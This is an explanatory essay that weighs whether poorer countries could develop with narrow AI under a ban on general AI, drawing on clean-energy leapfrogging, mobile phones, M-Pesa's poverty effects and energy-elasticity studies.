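# Clean-energy leapfrogging as a model for narrow AI: could poorer countries develop under a ban on general AI?

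## What is leapfrogging, and what would its AI version claim?

In development economics, leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one that richer countries used. The usual example is the mobile phone, which spread through countries that had hardly any landlines. The United Nations' trade and development body, UNCTAD, describes leapfrogging as bypassing intermediate stages of technology and lists farm drones and off-grid renewable power among the current opportunities.

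Some researchers and campaigners want an international ban on general AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. No such ban is in force. If governments agreed to one, poorer countries would give up a technology that might have benefited them greatly, and they could fairly ask what they would get instead. One answer borrows the idea of leapfrogging from clean energy. If a country can go straight to solar power without first relying on coal, perhaps it can also develop with specialised AI and without general AI. How good this answer is depends partly on what leapfrogging means, and people have used the term in several ways.

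### Goldemberg's proposal

José Goldemberg, a Brazilian nuclear physicist who ran São Paulo's state energy company in the 1980s, gave the energy version its best-known statement. In *Leapfrog energy technologies* (1998), he noted that about seventy percent of the world's people live in countries that want growth and development. He thought the environmental results could be disastrous if those countries copied the consumption patterns of the rich ones, but that they could avoid this by adopting modern, efficient technologies early in their development, skipping steps that the industrialised countries had gone through.

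He had been making the case for years. In *Technological Leapfrogging* (1992), he called it "the only way" to reconcile poorer countries' wish to modernise with the environmental damage of doing so. He wrote that a poorer country could either deploy a new technology before anyone else or bring in rich countries' best equipment at an early stage. For example, buyers in the state of São Paulo bought nearly 100,000 air conditioners a year, each drawing about a kilowatt, while the same manufacturers were building half-kilowatt units for export to the United States. Refitting the factories to make the efficient compressors in Brazil would cost about $50 million, which he expected the country to recover within the first year of production.

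In the air-conditioner case, Brazil skips an inefficient model of a machine it already makes. Goldemberg also describes a bigger jump, in which an efficient product lets people skip a whole system of wires and power stations. His essay for the Blue Planet Prize (2008), an environmental award, gives the example of a village that lights its houses with kerosene or candles. A compact fluorescent lamp needs a quarter of the power of an ordinary bulb, so little that a solar panel can run it economically, and the village can have electric light without connecting to the grid.

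Critics have complained that the term "leapfrogging" is loose, since it covers both cases. Perkins (2003), in *Environmental leapfrogging in developing countries*, found that few people had tried to define leapfrogging in practice, and that its advocates were vague about targets. A country that wants growth with no net greenhouse emissions needs far more radical technology, and far more help from the state, than one that wants to slow the growth of its emissions by a few percentage points. Energy for Growth Hub's *Assessing Energy Technology Leapfrogs* (2024) proposes specifying which new technology replaces which old one, and in which use. It sets three conditions for a good candidate: richer countries should already have proved the technology, it should spare the adopting country some costly infrastructure, and it should serve the user at least as well as the technology it replaces. The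 last condition, equal function for short, will matter a good deal for AI. Wind and solar farms do well by these tests as sources of cheap bulk electricity, while green hydrogen currently meets none of them.

Leapfrogging draws on an older idea about latecomers. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that a backward country may industrialise quite differently from an advanced one because it is backward. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, adds that in his view latecomers could skip several stages by adopting the leaders' technology, as Meiji Japan and Soviet Russia did. Later writers on the environment argued that latecomers have an advantage because they have yet to install most of their equipment, so they are freer to choose their technology. An established technology gets cheaper with use, and suppliers and infrastructure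 grow up around it until it is hard to replace, which Perkins describes as lock-in.

### Three claims under one word

People who say that a country has leapfrogged, or could, may be making any of three claims.

- **Skipping.** The country takes up the newer technology without having built the older one.
- **Cleaner growth.** The country grows with less energy or pollution than richer countries needed at a similar stage.
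- **Prosperity.** The country becomes rich by the new route.

Each needs a different kind of evidence. Counting phones and landlines, or solar panels and grid connections, is enough to show skipping. Showing cleaner growth requires comparing whole economies, usually by energy intensity, the energy a country uses for each unit of GDP. Total energy use is intensity multiplied by GDP, so it can rise even when intensity falls. If intensity falls by 3% a year while the economy grows by 6%, energy use still rises by nearly 3%.

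Goldemberg tends to treat skipping a technology and growing more cleanly as the same thing. His essay for the Blue Planet Prize presents falling energy intensity, mobile phones and village lamps as examples of one process. He did have evidence on whole economies. His chapter *Leapfrogging strategies for developing countries* reported that energy intensity rises as a country builds its heavy industry, peaks and then declines, and that latecomers had reached lower peaks than the pioneers. But the chapter also says that intensity was rising in the developing countries of the day, with the notable exception of China, and it partly blames outdated technology that industrialised countries had foisted on them. A country can skip landlines and build coal plants in the same decade. Scientific American quoted Goldemberg on how poorer countries "can jump right ahead and use modern technology, like cell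 phones", then pointed out that China was building coal-fired power stations at a rate of one a week.

Successful leapfrogging, whether by skipping a stage or making a new path, does not by itself show that incomes will catch up. Lee (2019), in *Economics of Technological Leapfrogging*, argues that latecomers sometimes skip stages and sometimes make their own path. CSIS's *The Need for a Leapfrog Strategy* draws a similar distinction. It treats mobile phones as a skipped stage and mobile payments as a new path, which it considers better than the credit cards of rich countries.

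Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, give a formal model of how a lagging country might overtake a leader. Two countries have equal workforces, and one leads in manufacturing because it has long practice with the current technology. A better technology then appears. Beginners with the new technology produce less than experienced users of the old one, so firms in the leading country have good reason to ignore it. Firms in the lagging country pay lower wages, so they can profit from it earlier. How much earlier depends on μ, the share of spending that goes to manufactured goods. At the start, the leader's wages are μ/(1−μ) times the laggard's, so the new technology becomes profitable in the lagging country as soon as its productivity exceeds (1−μ)/μ of the leader's productivity with the old one. If μ is 0.6, the leader's wages are 1.5 times the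 laggard's, and the new technology need only be a little more than two-thirds as productive. The lagging country then learns by doing and overtakes the leader if the new technology has enough room to improve.

In this model, leapfrogging depends on experience and wages, not on old equipment. The conditions are also fairly strict. The new technology must eventually become more productive than the old one, and the skills people gain with it must stay in the country. A household that buys an imported solar lamp benefits from better light, but the purchase does not give its country the skills to run a solar industry.

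Evidence that a country skipped a technology does not show that it grew more cleanly, and neither finding shows that it will get rich. Watson and Sauter's *Sustainable innovation through leapfrogging* (2011) concluded from the literature and four case studies that leapfrogging is possible, but that the reasons for success differed in each case. Whether it brings prosperity is still an open question, even for energy. DW's *Can developing countries leapfrog fossil fuels?* (2026) reports that there is little research on whether gas or renewables would pay better for countries such as Mozambique and Senegal, which have not yet committed to either.

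### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and general AI

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or field, such as a program that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis.

A general-purpose model learns from broad data and can do many tasks. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the familiar example. The same model can translate a health leaflet and write software.

General AI would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. For example, a single system could reason as well as a good doctor or civil engineer, and learn another profession without programmers rebuilding it. Proposed bans define general AI differently, and a ban might or might not cover general-purpose models. This uncertainty extends to tools that seem narrow, because an app that only answers farmers' questions about crop disease may run on a general-purpose model.

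Those who propose a ban fear that companies will build systems more capable than the people overseeing them before anyone knows how to control such systems. They think loss of control or deliberate misuse could kill enormous numbers of people or end human control over the future. They want a prohibition because they doubt that anyone could repair the mistake afterwards, and they want it to be international because the harm would cross borders. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect the effects to fall disproportionately on countries with long-standing vulnerabilities such as weak state institutions, although the Global North builds most of these systems.

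### The argument for AI

In the AI version of leapfrogging, general AI takes the place of fossil fuel and narrow AI takes the place of solar power. The global harm that gives countries a reason to skip a technology is the risk of catastrophe instead of emissions. The comparison fits badly in one respect, because general AI is the "older" technology only in the sense that it is the one to be skipped. Coal really is older than solar power, and there is a record of what it did for Britain and the United States. No country has grown rich on general AI, so there is no similar record from which to estimate what a country would lose by going without it.

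Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A ban on general AI would bind poorer countries as well as rich ones.
2. Narrow AI would stay legal.
3. Narrow AI would do most of what poorer countries' development needs.
4. Poorer countries could afford narrow AI and put it to use.
5. Therefore the ban would not cost poorer countries their development.

Nobody seems to have made this whole argument. Some people have compared runaway AI to runaway climate change, but the premises about poorer countries come from people working on separate problems. People drafting treaties and ban proposals discuss which AI would remain legal. In the discussion around *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, one contributor says that good narrow AI could deliver almost all the specific benefits people imagine getting from general AI, and gives examples from medicine and climate engineering.

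Development institutions write about cheap AI tools, usually without a ban in mind. Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth* reports that the World Bank promotes "small AI", affordable applications that work with weak connections and limited skills. SecDev's *The AI Paradox* (2025) comes closest to the language of leapfrogging, suggesting that poor countries may overtake rich ones by training small models on local knowledge. Combining the case for such tools with the case for a ban is an inference, and evidence for either one does not support the other.

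Even without a ban, some people doubt that developing countries could leapfrog with AI. Asked whether they could do so as Africa had with mobile money, the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, replied "I'm not certain that is completely clear to me" (GovInsider, *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*). Mousa (2026), in *AI won’t be the next leapfrog miracle*, thinks poor countries stand to gain less from AI than rich ones. If she is right, narrow AI would do less for development than its advocates hope, but poor countries might also lose less from a ban.

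The conclusion could mean only that poorer countries could still develop under the ban, much as others did before there was any AI. It could also mean that they would do as well as they would have done with general AI, but "most of what development needs" is not enough to support that stronger claim. Narrow AI would have to work as well as general AI, or nearly as well, across the uses that matter. The stronger claim also requires a forecast of the world without a ban, and forecasts differ widely. *AI and the future of development* describes one future in which AI brings personalised education, healthcare and cheaper energy at scale, and another in which automation makes cheap labour less of an advantage, so that factories return to rich countries and poorer ones can no longer take the route that Bangladesh and Vietnam took. In that second future, a ban might spare poorer countries some harm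 even if narrow AI did little for them, though narrow automation could also take factory work away.

The argument also does not imply that poorer countries would catch up. In the model of Brezis and colleagues, the leading country falls behind because it stays with the technology it knows. Under a ban on general AI, rich countries could use narrow AI too, and they would have more money and more engineers to put it to use.

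The premise that poorer countries could afford and use narrow AI may be the most ordinary one and the hardest to satisfy. Nearly every technology needs complements, such as electricity, skills or credit, to be useful. Goldemberg quoted a consultancy's warning that in developing countries machinery had tended to outpace the training and institutions needed to sustain it. A program that reads chest X-rays may cost very little to copy, but the clinic still needs an X-ray machine, power to run it, and drugs for the patients it finds.

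## Why did mobile phones and mobile money spread without landlines and bank branches?

Mobile phones needed complements too, such as masts, power and airtime sellers, but these were cheaper to provide than a telephone line to every house. In much of sub-Saharan Africa fewer than one adult in fifty had a landline, according to Mousa, yet mobile networks spread to about half the region's adults within two decades. Mobile money spread in a similar way in Kenya, where banks reached few customers outside Nairobi and the larger towns when the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by text message, in 2007. Less than ten years later, at least one person in 96% of Kenyan households used mobile money.

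### Landlines and masts

A landline network needs exchanges and a wire to every customer. Most of the money must be spent before anyone makes a call, and a competitor would have to lay a second set of wires along the same streets. Economists call this a natural monopoly, because one company can serve the market more cheaply than two. Brookings' *Advancing Technological Diffusion in Developing Countries* (2016) explains that the state therefore usually provided landlines, and that poor and badly governed countries built too few of them.

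Mobile networks share some of these characteristics, but to a much lesser degree. One mast serves everybody in range who owns a handset, so adding another customer costs the operator very little. A company can also start in the towns, where people will pay, and put up more masts as the money comes in. This allowed private investors to take part. By 2018, for example, the British company Vodafone held 40% of Safaricom and the Kenyan government held 35%.

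Poor customers are expensive to bill because an operator that sends monthly bills needs an address for each customer and some confidence that the customer will pay. But in most countries people buy airtime in advance, typically on a scratch card with a code that they type into the phone. Suri and Jack (2016) point out in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* that a network of airtime sellers replaces a complicated billing system.

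African operators did not have to develop any of the equipment. Companies in rich countries had been selling handsets and networks for years before the boom in sub-Saharan Africa, which Energy for Growth Hub places between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

Landlines still mattered to early mobile phone users. Most early calls from mobile phones went to landlines, according to a 2008 review by Sauter and Watson cited by Energy for Growth Hub. A phone is useful only if there is someone to call, and at first the people mobile users needed to reach, in offices and government departments, presumably had landlines. So African countries used their small landline networks and avoided the expense of extending them to everyone.

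Bad landlines also made mobile phones more attractive. For a family with no telephone, a mobile made calls possible rather than just more convenient. Waverman, Meschi and Fuss estimated in 2005 that mobile phones might add twice as much to growth in developing countries as in developed ones, because mobiles were the main way to communicate where there were few fixed lines. *The Use of Mobile Phones for Development in Africa* reports this estimate and adds that other estimates vary.

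Better-off people got mobile phones before the poor did. In 1999, one Kenyan in a thousand had a mobile phone, and those few were not poor, according to the World Bank's blog *Africa Can End Poverty*. The gap lasted longer elsewhere. The World Economic Forum (2015) reported that access among India's rural poor could be as low as 1%, about the same as among city dwellers in the early 1990s.

### How M-Pesa moves money

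M-Pesa grew out of a British aid project. In 2000 the UK's Department for International Development funded work on private financial services in East Africa, with £1 million for Vodafone to develop a product that ran on mobile phones. The planners expected it to handle small loans, but customers were more interested in sending money to each other.

Kenyans were already using airtime to send money before M-Pesa. Operators let customers transfer airtime to one another at little or no cost, so a worker in the city could buy some and send it to a relative, who then sold it to a neighbour for cash. The neighbour might pay a little less than face value. M-Pesa turned this practice into a formal service, so the relative no longer had to find a willing neighbour.

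Suppose a man in Nairobi wants to send 1,000 shillings to his mother in a village.

1. He gives the cash to an M-Pesa agent, who is usually a shopkeeper or petrol station and may already sell airtime.
2. The agent credits his M-Pesa account with 1,000 shillings of electronic money, known as e-float.
3. He enters his mother's number and the amount on his phone, and a text message moves the balance to her account.
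4. She goes to an agent near her, gives up the electronic balance and receives banknotes. Safaricom pays the agents a commission.

Safaricom holds customers' deposits in trust accounts at a few commercial banks. The mother's agent pays her from the cash in the shop, so no banknotes travel from Nairobi to the village. An agent who runs short of cash cannot pay her, which is one reason it helps to have several agents nearby.

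Building M-Pesa's agent network was as much of an achievement as building the software. Kenya had roughly 1,000 cash machines when M-Pesa started. There were 23,000 M-Pesa agents by 2010 and 110,000 by 2014. Shops acting as agents were a cheap substitute for bank branches because they already had premises, staff and a till.

Kenya's regulators helped by not applying banking rules to M-Pesa. M-Pesa paid no interest and made no loans, so its accounts did not count as bank accounts and Safaricom did not have to follow those rules. A customer could open an M-Pesa account in minutes, whereas opening a bank account might take weeks. The banks lobbied the central bank to regulate M-Pesa as a bank and failed. Critics had complained for years about Kenya's loose regulation, because banks and phone companies faced little competition, earned large profits and did little for poor customers. Brookings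 observes that people began to see this loose regulation as a virtue after it had allowed M-Pesa to enter the market. Some other countries allow mobile money only in partnership with a bank and under full banking rules.

M-Pesa did without bank branches but still relied on banks, which held its customers' money from the start. From 2010 the central bank let banks use shops as agents, as M-Pesa did. Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa later launched M-Shwari, a bank account that customers open and run from an ordinary phone. The account pays interest, and the bank decides how much to lend partly based on the customer's use of airtime and mobile money. More than 10 million Kenyans had an M-Shwari account by April 2015.

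### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

Nearly every Kenyan household uses M-Pesa, which shows that Kenyans skipped a technology but not that M-Pesa made them less poor. Whether it did is hard to establish because the first customers were better off than average, so if M-Pesa users are richer than other people, they may have been richer to begin with.

Jack and Suri (2014) found in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* that when a household without M-Pesa lost a job or a harvest, its consumption fell by 7%. Households with M-Pesa had no such fall, because they received more money from more people, some of them further away. Alinaghi (2019), in *Mobile money, risk sharing, and transaction costs*, repeated the analysis and found the results robust apart from a few minor differences.

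The 2016 study asked about the longer run. Interviewers visited 3,000 households in 118 districts in 2008 and went back several times up to 2014. Suri and Jack did not compare users with non-users. They compared households according to how many M-Pesa agents had opened within a kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010. In simplified form, their equation was

y = a + b·ΔA + controls + district effect + error

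where y is an outcome in 2014, such as consumption per person, and ΔA is the number of extra agents. The controls are the age and sex of the head of the household. The district effect means that the study compares each household with others in its own district, so a rich district with many agents cannot produce the result by itself. The number of interest is b, the difference that one more agent makes.

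This works only if agents did not choose places that were about to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack give several reasons to think they did not, at least in the early years. Safaricom had more applications than it could handle, and outside Nairobi it had little idea where the applicants were. The growth in agents was not correlated with the characteristics of nearby households in 2008 or, in a separate survey, with how much food rural households consumed in 2007. Suri and Jack ignored agents who opened after 2010, when companies may have begun to pick their locations more carefully.

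Each extra agent was associated with a fall of 0.7 percentage points in extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $1.25 a day. The average household had gained 4.7 agents, so the average effect was about 3.3 points. Suri and Jack applied this effect to Kenya outside Nairobi and the far north, then subtracted 17% to allow for households they could not trace. They estimated that mobile money had lifted 194,000 households, or about 2% of all households in Kenya, out of extreme poverty. This commonly quoted figure is extrapolated from a survey that had reached 1,608 households by 2014.

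The effects were larger for households headed by women. Among them, a household that had gained six agents consumed about 18.5% more per person than one that had gained none, and was 9.2 percentage points less likely to be extremely poor. The same kind of extrapolation suggests that 185,000 women moved from farming into business or retail as their main work. Suri gave MIT News the example of a woman who used to grow vegetables and now sells them at market or opens a food stall.

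The results are less secure for the population as a whole. Suri and Jack also looked at how much each household's consumption had changed since 2008, which removes any differences that existed by then. On that measure, the gain was smaller but still clear for households headed by women, and it disappeared for households overall. The estimate of 194,000 uses poverty in 2014 rather than the change since 2008, so it depends more heavily on the assumption that agents opened more or less at random. But M-Pesa had been running for more than a year by the first survey, so measuring from 2008 would miss any early gains.

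Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, reject the study almost entirely. They say that it has no control group, and that wealth probably attracted agents rather than agents creating wealth. The criticism about the control group is too strong, because more than half the households in the study saw no growth in the number of agents nearby, and these serve as the comparison. The point about wealth is fair in general, but Suri and Jack had tested for it and found no sign of it before 2010. However, their districts held about 3,000 households each, and within a district, a household close to the market may have had both more agents and better prospects than one a few kilometres away.

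Bateman and his colleagues also object that most small businesses fail, citing a Kenyan survey in which almost 46% of micro, small and medium-sized firms closed within a year. This objection matters less because Suri and Jack measured household consumption in 2014, several years after the agents arrived. If a woman in Suri and Jack's sample had opened a stall and lost her savings, the average would already include her low consumption.

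A more damaging objection is that new businesses take customers from old ones. If a woman near an M-Pesa agent opens a vegetable stall and her neighbour's stall loses half its trade, Kenya has not gained much. If the neighbour lives further from an agent, her loss could even add to M-Pesa's measured benefit, because it widens the income gap between households near agents and those further away. Suri and Jack did not measure this effect, which could make the national figure too high, although nobody has shown by how much.

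Bateman and colleagues also worry about debt. M-Shwari lends at the touch of a button, and they describe young Kenyans borrowing to gamble. Suri and Jack did find that savings rose where agents arrived, but their survey ended in 2014, so it doesn't show what happened to borrowers afterwards. Another complaint is that M-Pesa helps people with well-off relatives more than people without them. Suri and Jack accept that part of the extra consumption could come from transfers between households. Such transfers can still lift people out of poverty, but they don't add to the country's income.

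Safaricom made a profit of about $620 million in the year to March 2019, and M-Pesa brought in 31% of its revenue. Bateman and his colleagues argue that most of this wealth left Kenya. A country can therefore adopt a new technology very successfully while foreign shareholders take much of the return, although the profits don't measure whether Kenyan households were better off.

Suri and Jack do not seem to have answered the 2019 paper. Jack and Suri (2012) had answered earlier critics, writing that the poor had been slower than the rich to take up mobile money but were increasingly using it, and that the data did not support the idea that M-Pesa harmed them. In Business Daily's *Why criticism of fintechs’ role in war on poverty is totally misplaced*, George Nyabuga of the University of Nairobi defended the 2016 study against Bateman's 2018 newspaper article, arguing that the study had passed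 peer review and that no other serious study had disproved it. Neither of his points deals with the displaced stallholder. There is good evidence that M-Pesa protects families from bad luck, and fairly good evidence that it helped households headed by women. The figure of 194,000 is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

### Where the phones and the money stopped

Kenya was unusually well suited to mobile money. South Africa had it earlier, but its two large operators, Vodacom and MTN, had closed their services by late 2016. Suri and Jack attribute the closures to high running costs and to the large number of South Africans who already had bank accounts.

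At the end of 2015, 93 countries had mobile money services. Customers had used only 134 million of the 411 million registered accounts, about a third, in the previous 90 days. Nineteen countries had more mobile money accounts than bank accounts. These totals are more than ten years old, and the number of accounts is weak evidence of who relies on them.

The spread of phones is also only a limited guide to internet access. M-Pesa works by text message on the cheapest handset, but many newer services need mobile broadband, which far fewer people use. In sub-Saharan Africa, 13% of people live outside the range of any mobile broadband signal and a further 60% live within range but do not use it, according to Mousa's essay of June 2026. That leaves about 27% who do. More masts would help the 13%, but they would not be enough to bring the 60% online, because those people already have a signal.

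Price is one obstacle for them. The cheapest internet-capable device costs about 99% of a month's income for the poorest fifth of the region's people. An operator can spread the cost of bringing a signal to a village over thousands of customers, but each household has to buy its own handset.

Several writers have concluded that the mobile phone is an exception. NextBillion's *The Limits of Leapfrogging* (2008) calls it "rather unusual" among technologies that might let poor countries skip a stage. James, in *The distributional effects of leapfrogging in mobile phones*, finds that mobile phones tended to benefit developing countries fairly equally, and regards this as very much the exception in technological relations between rich and poor countries. Entrepreneurs and researchers at a 2014 Brookings meeting were told that a new technology that gains a foothold in industrialised countries is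 almost certain to spread widely there, but that developing countries very rarely adopt one widely enough to count as leapfrogging.

The people at that meeting blamed two things. The first was a lack of knowledge. Sellers and users have to learn how a technology fits into daily life, and they learn faster if they have already mastered something similar. This weakens the usual argument that backwardness is an advantage. A country with bad landlines had more to gain from mobile phones, but a country with little experience of machinery or computers may find the next technology harder to use. The second was the business environment. A company selling a new product needs suppliers, finance, electricity, ports and predictable rules, and mobile phones needed less of all this than most products do.

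Calestous Juma, who taught development at Harvard, objected more broadly that no advanced economy developed without industrialising, and that industrialisation requires infrastructure (Quartz Africa, *Leapfrogging is overrated, says a Harvard development professor*). Mobile phones let African countries avoid one large infrastructure investment, but those countries still need roads and power stations.

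### Thurber's three tests

The last section's three conditions under which leapfrogging is likely to succeed come from an Energy for Growth Hub memo by Mark Thurber, a Stanford energy researcher. He derived them from the spread of mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa, then used them to grade energy technologies.

- **Proven in mature markets.** Rich countries had fully commercialised mobile phones, so African operators bought a product that worked.
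- **Avoids costly infrastructure.** Operators could connect new customers without extending the landline network.
- **Equal or better function.** A mobile phone does what a landline does and can go anywhere. Thurber gives the examples of small farmers who check crop prices before selling and tuberculosis patients who use their phones to keep to their treatment.

Thurber based the tests on mobile phones, so mobile phones pass them easily. Watson and Sauter found that the reasons for success differ from case to case, which is a reason not to treat any such list as a law. M-Pesa is a better check on the tests because Thurber did not base them on it, and it does not pass all of them.

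The first mobile money services opened in South Africa and the Philippines, and Kenya then showed other countries how well they could work. Rich countries had already proved the phones and text messaging these services relied on, but not mobile money itself. This suggests that a poorer country can sometimes go first with a new service if the equipment it runs on is already reliable and cheap.

M-Pesa saved Kenya the cost of building thousands of bank branches, but it needed a very large network of shops with cash in the till, and banks to hold the deposits.

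Whether M-Pesa matched the service it replaced depends on what the customer had before. In 2007, an M-Pesa account did less than a bank account because it paid no interest and offered no loans. That hardly mattered to a Kenyan villager with no bank branch within reach, for whom M-Pesa was a great improvement on trying to sell airtime to a neighbour. It added much less for the many South Africans who already had bank accounts.

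## Have poorer countries grown with less energy and less fossil fuel than rich countries did?

Mobile phones show that poorer countries can skip a single technology, but not that a whole economy can grow more cleanly than rich countries' economies once did. Up to 2006, poorer countries don't seem to have managed this with energy, although economists disagree. Many have since taken up solar power quickly, but it still supplies only a small part of the energy they use.

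### Poorer countries now and rich countries then

People in poorer countries use less energy than people in rich ones, partly because they can afford less. Kemp reports in *Developing countries need better access to low-emission energy technologies* that in 2019, countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had 83% of the world's people and used 60% of its energy. Their energy use per person was therefore less than a third of the OECD's. This gap can't show whether poorer countries have leapfrogged. For that, we need to compare them with rich countries at the time when those countries had similar incomes.

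Arthur van Benthem, an economist at the Wharton School, used to work on long-term energy scenarios at the oil company Shell. He told the Breakthrough Institute in *Leapfrog or Backfire?* that his team had assumed efficient technology would make China's energy use grow more slowly than rich countries' had during their development. He later tested that assumption in *Energy Leapfrogging* (van Benthem 2015), using data on energy use, energy prices and GDP for 76 countries from 1960 to 2006.

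His main measure was the income elasticity of energy demand, the percentage by which energy use rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is ε and energy prices stay the same, doubling income multiplies energy use by 2^ε. Energy use therefore doubles if the elasticity is 1 and rises by about 41% if it is 0.5.

A poorer country has leapfrogged only if its income elasticity of energy use is lower than the rich countries' was, or if it uses less energy than they did at the same income. Falling energy intensity is not enough, because intensity falls as a country gets richer whenever the elasticity is below 1, and the rich countries' intensity may have fallen in the same way at the same income.

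Energy use also responds slowly to income, because people keep cars and boilers for years. Van Benthem's model therefore lets each year's energy use depend partly on the previous year's, as Liddle and Huntington (2020) explain in *Prices, Income and Energy Demand*, a review of the field. The long-run elasticity is the immediate effect of income divided by one minus the effect of last year's energy use. If those effects were 0.1 and 0.85, the long-run elasticity would be 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67.

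The two groups of countries overlap at incomes between $3,500 and $10,000 per person. A conference version of van Benthem's paper gives five pairs of long-run elasticities for this range. The pairs differ in how they treat year effects, which account for changes that affect many countries in the same year, such as a world recession.

| Year effects | Poorer countries | Rich countries in the past | p-value |
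|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all countries | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.066 |
| Separate for poorer and rich countries | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.104 |
| Separate for each income band | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.439 |
| Separate for each band and group | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.706 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.641 |

The figures in the top row imply that doubling income would raise energy use by about 59% in a poorer country today, compared with 18% in a rich country in the past, which is the opposite of leapfrogging. But the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, because a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the true elasticities were equal (p = 0.066). The estimate for rich countries is also very rough, with a standard error of 0.23, so the true elasticity could plausibly be as high as 0.69 or slightly below zero.

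The poorer countries' elasticity is higher in every row, so the estimates don't support the idea that their growth needed less energy. But some are too imprecise to rule it out. With separate year effects for each band and group, the standard errors are 0.26 and 0.31, so the estimates could miss a fair amount of leapfrogging. Van Benthem's results are better read as a failure to find leapfrogging than as proof that growth has become more energy-intensive.

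The elasticities in the table come from the conference version. Van Benthem reaches the same conclusion in the published article, that growth in today's poorer countries is no less energy-intensive than rich countries' growth was. He also compared how much energy countries used at the same income and again found no saving, though he gives this comparison less weight because climate and geography affect it.

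Forecasters had assumed that developing countries would need less energy to grow than rich countries had. Van Benthem told the magazine Knowledge at Wharton that even the highest projection in the International Energy Agency's annual outlook was based on future growth in developing countries being 50% less energy-intensive than rich countries' growth had been. Without that assumption, he calculated, developing countries' energy use would grow by 123% between 2010 and 2035 instead of 72%.

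### Why efficient machines did not lower the total

Individual machines did become more efficient. Refrigerators in the United States used a quarter as much energy in 2008 as in 1970, and today's developing countries generally make a ton of steel with less energy than rich countries once did. Van Benthem gives two main reasons why these savings did not show up in the totals.

One is that people at a given income now buy more things that use energy. Cars, for example, have become much cheaper. When van Benthem spoke to the Breakthrough Institute, an Indian family could buy a small Suzuki for $3,500 that ran 40 miles on a gallon. The Suzuki is far more efficient than early American cars, but its low price also lets more of India's poorer families own one. If a new car burns half as much fuel per mile and twice as many families drive one the same distance, the country saves no fuel.

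Economists call this a rebound effect. Van Benthem thinks the direct effect is small, meaning that people don't use an efficient machine much more just because it is cheaper to run. He attaches more importance to the new products that cheap energy services make possible, from air conditioning to the bright screens that advertise films. Manufacturers also use some of the efficiency gains to make products larger and more powerful. One study of American cars estimated that fuel efficiency would have improved four times as much between 1980 and 2006 if cars had kept their 1980 weight and horsepower.

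His other reason is industrial outsourcing. China makes steel and other heavy goods for customers in richer countries, and the energy used to make them appears in China's statistics. Rich countries had no such customers in the 1960s, because there were no richer countries to move factories to them. When van Benthem analysed sectors separately, he found that outsourcing did not fully account for the missing savings. He attributes the lack of leapfrogging outside industry to the shift in what people buy.

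Efficient technology could still have benefited poorer countries under either explanation. A family with a refrigerator and a car is better off than an American family that had neither at the same income. The family has gained comfort and mobility, though the country's energy use has not fallen. Outsourcing is harder to dismiss as a statistical quirk, because steel that China exports to Europe still provides wages and profits in China. A poorer country that hopes to grow by manufacturing for export will need the energy too.

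### Other economists' estimates

The energy economists Brantley Liddle and Hillard Huntington reached the opposite conclusion in a 2019 working paper, *Leap-Frogging and Energy Consumption*. They compared 34 countries outside the OECD with 26 or 27 members, using data from 1960 to 2016, and found that industrialising countries' growth was less energy-intensive than OECD countries' growth had been at the same income. By a rough calculation, leapfrogging had cut the growth rate of energy use outside the OECD by about 35%. If energy use would otherwise have grown by 4% a year, for example, it grew by 2.6%.

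Better price data may explain part of the disagreement. Van Benthem's country-by-country prices began in 1978, according to the 2020 review, while Liddle and Huntington had prices for the early industrialisers from the 1960s and 1970s. Energy became much more expensive in the 1970s, so an estimate without good prices for earlier years could confuse the effect of cheap energy with the effect of rising income.

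But Liddle and Huntington say that their result depends on how they match countries by income, and on the rules they use for when technology passes from one group to the other. A finding that depends on such choices is not very secure. The journal *World Development* published their work on the question in 2021 as *There's technology improvement, but is there economy-wide energy leapfrogging?*

Other work points to a surprisingly steady relationship between energy and income. Burke and Csereklyei (2016) cite an earlier comparison of countries that put the elasticity at around 0.7 and found it quite stable over time. Liddle and Huntington's review also gives about 0.7, from 37 OECD countries and 41 others, with no sign that it changes systematically as countries get richer. (Van Benthem disagrees on this point. In his estimate with the same year effects for all countries, the elasticity falls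 from 0.83 in the poorest countries to 0.04 in the richest.)

Leapfrogging would mean that a country reaching $5,000 a head today uses less energy than one that reached it in 1970. A stable elasticity does not by itself rule this out, because every country might use, say, a fifth less energy than before at every income, and its energy use would still rise by the same percentage for a given percentage rise in income. Van Benthem's comparison of amounts therefore matters as well as his elasticities.

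Poorer countries also differ widely around the average of 0.7. The review describes a 2002 study of 96 countries by Gately and Huntington. Outside the OECD, the elasticity was about 1.0 in countries whose income had grown steadily by at least 2% a year, and about 0.5 in oil importers whose growth was slow and uneven. So in the countries that were developing successfully, energy use grew about as fast as the economy.

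The claim of cleaner growth therefore remains unproven for total energy use. Even if Liddle and Huntington are right, leapfrogging slowed the rise in poorer countries' energy use by about a third but did not stop it.

### Solar power and coal

These studies measure energy use, but the climate depends on carbon emissions. If a country doubles its energy use and all the extra comes from solar panels, its elasticity is the same as if it had burned coal, but its emissions hardly rise. Van Benthem's data also end in 2006, before solar power became cheap, so he could not have observed a switch to it.

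Solar power may even change the relationship between energy and income. Electric motors are more than three times as efficient as petrol engines, so a country that went straight to electric motorcycles would need less energy for the same journeys. This figure comes from *The electric fast-track for emerging markets* (Walter, Butler-Sloss and colleagues, 2026), which makes the strongest recent case that poorer countries are skipping fossil fuels. Ember, a think tank that advocates clean energy, produced the report with the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of 74 poorer countries especially exposed to climate change.

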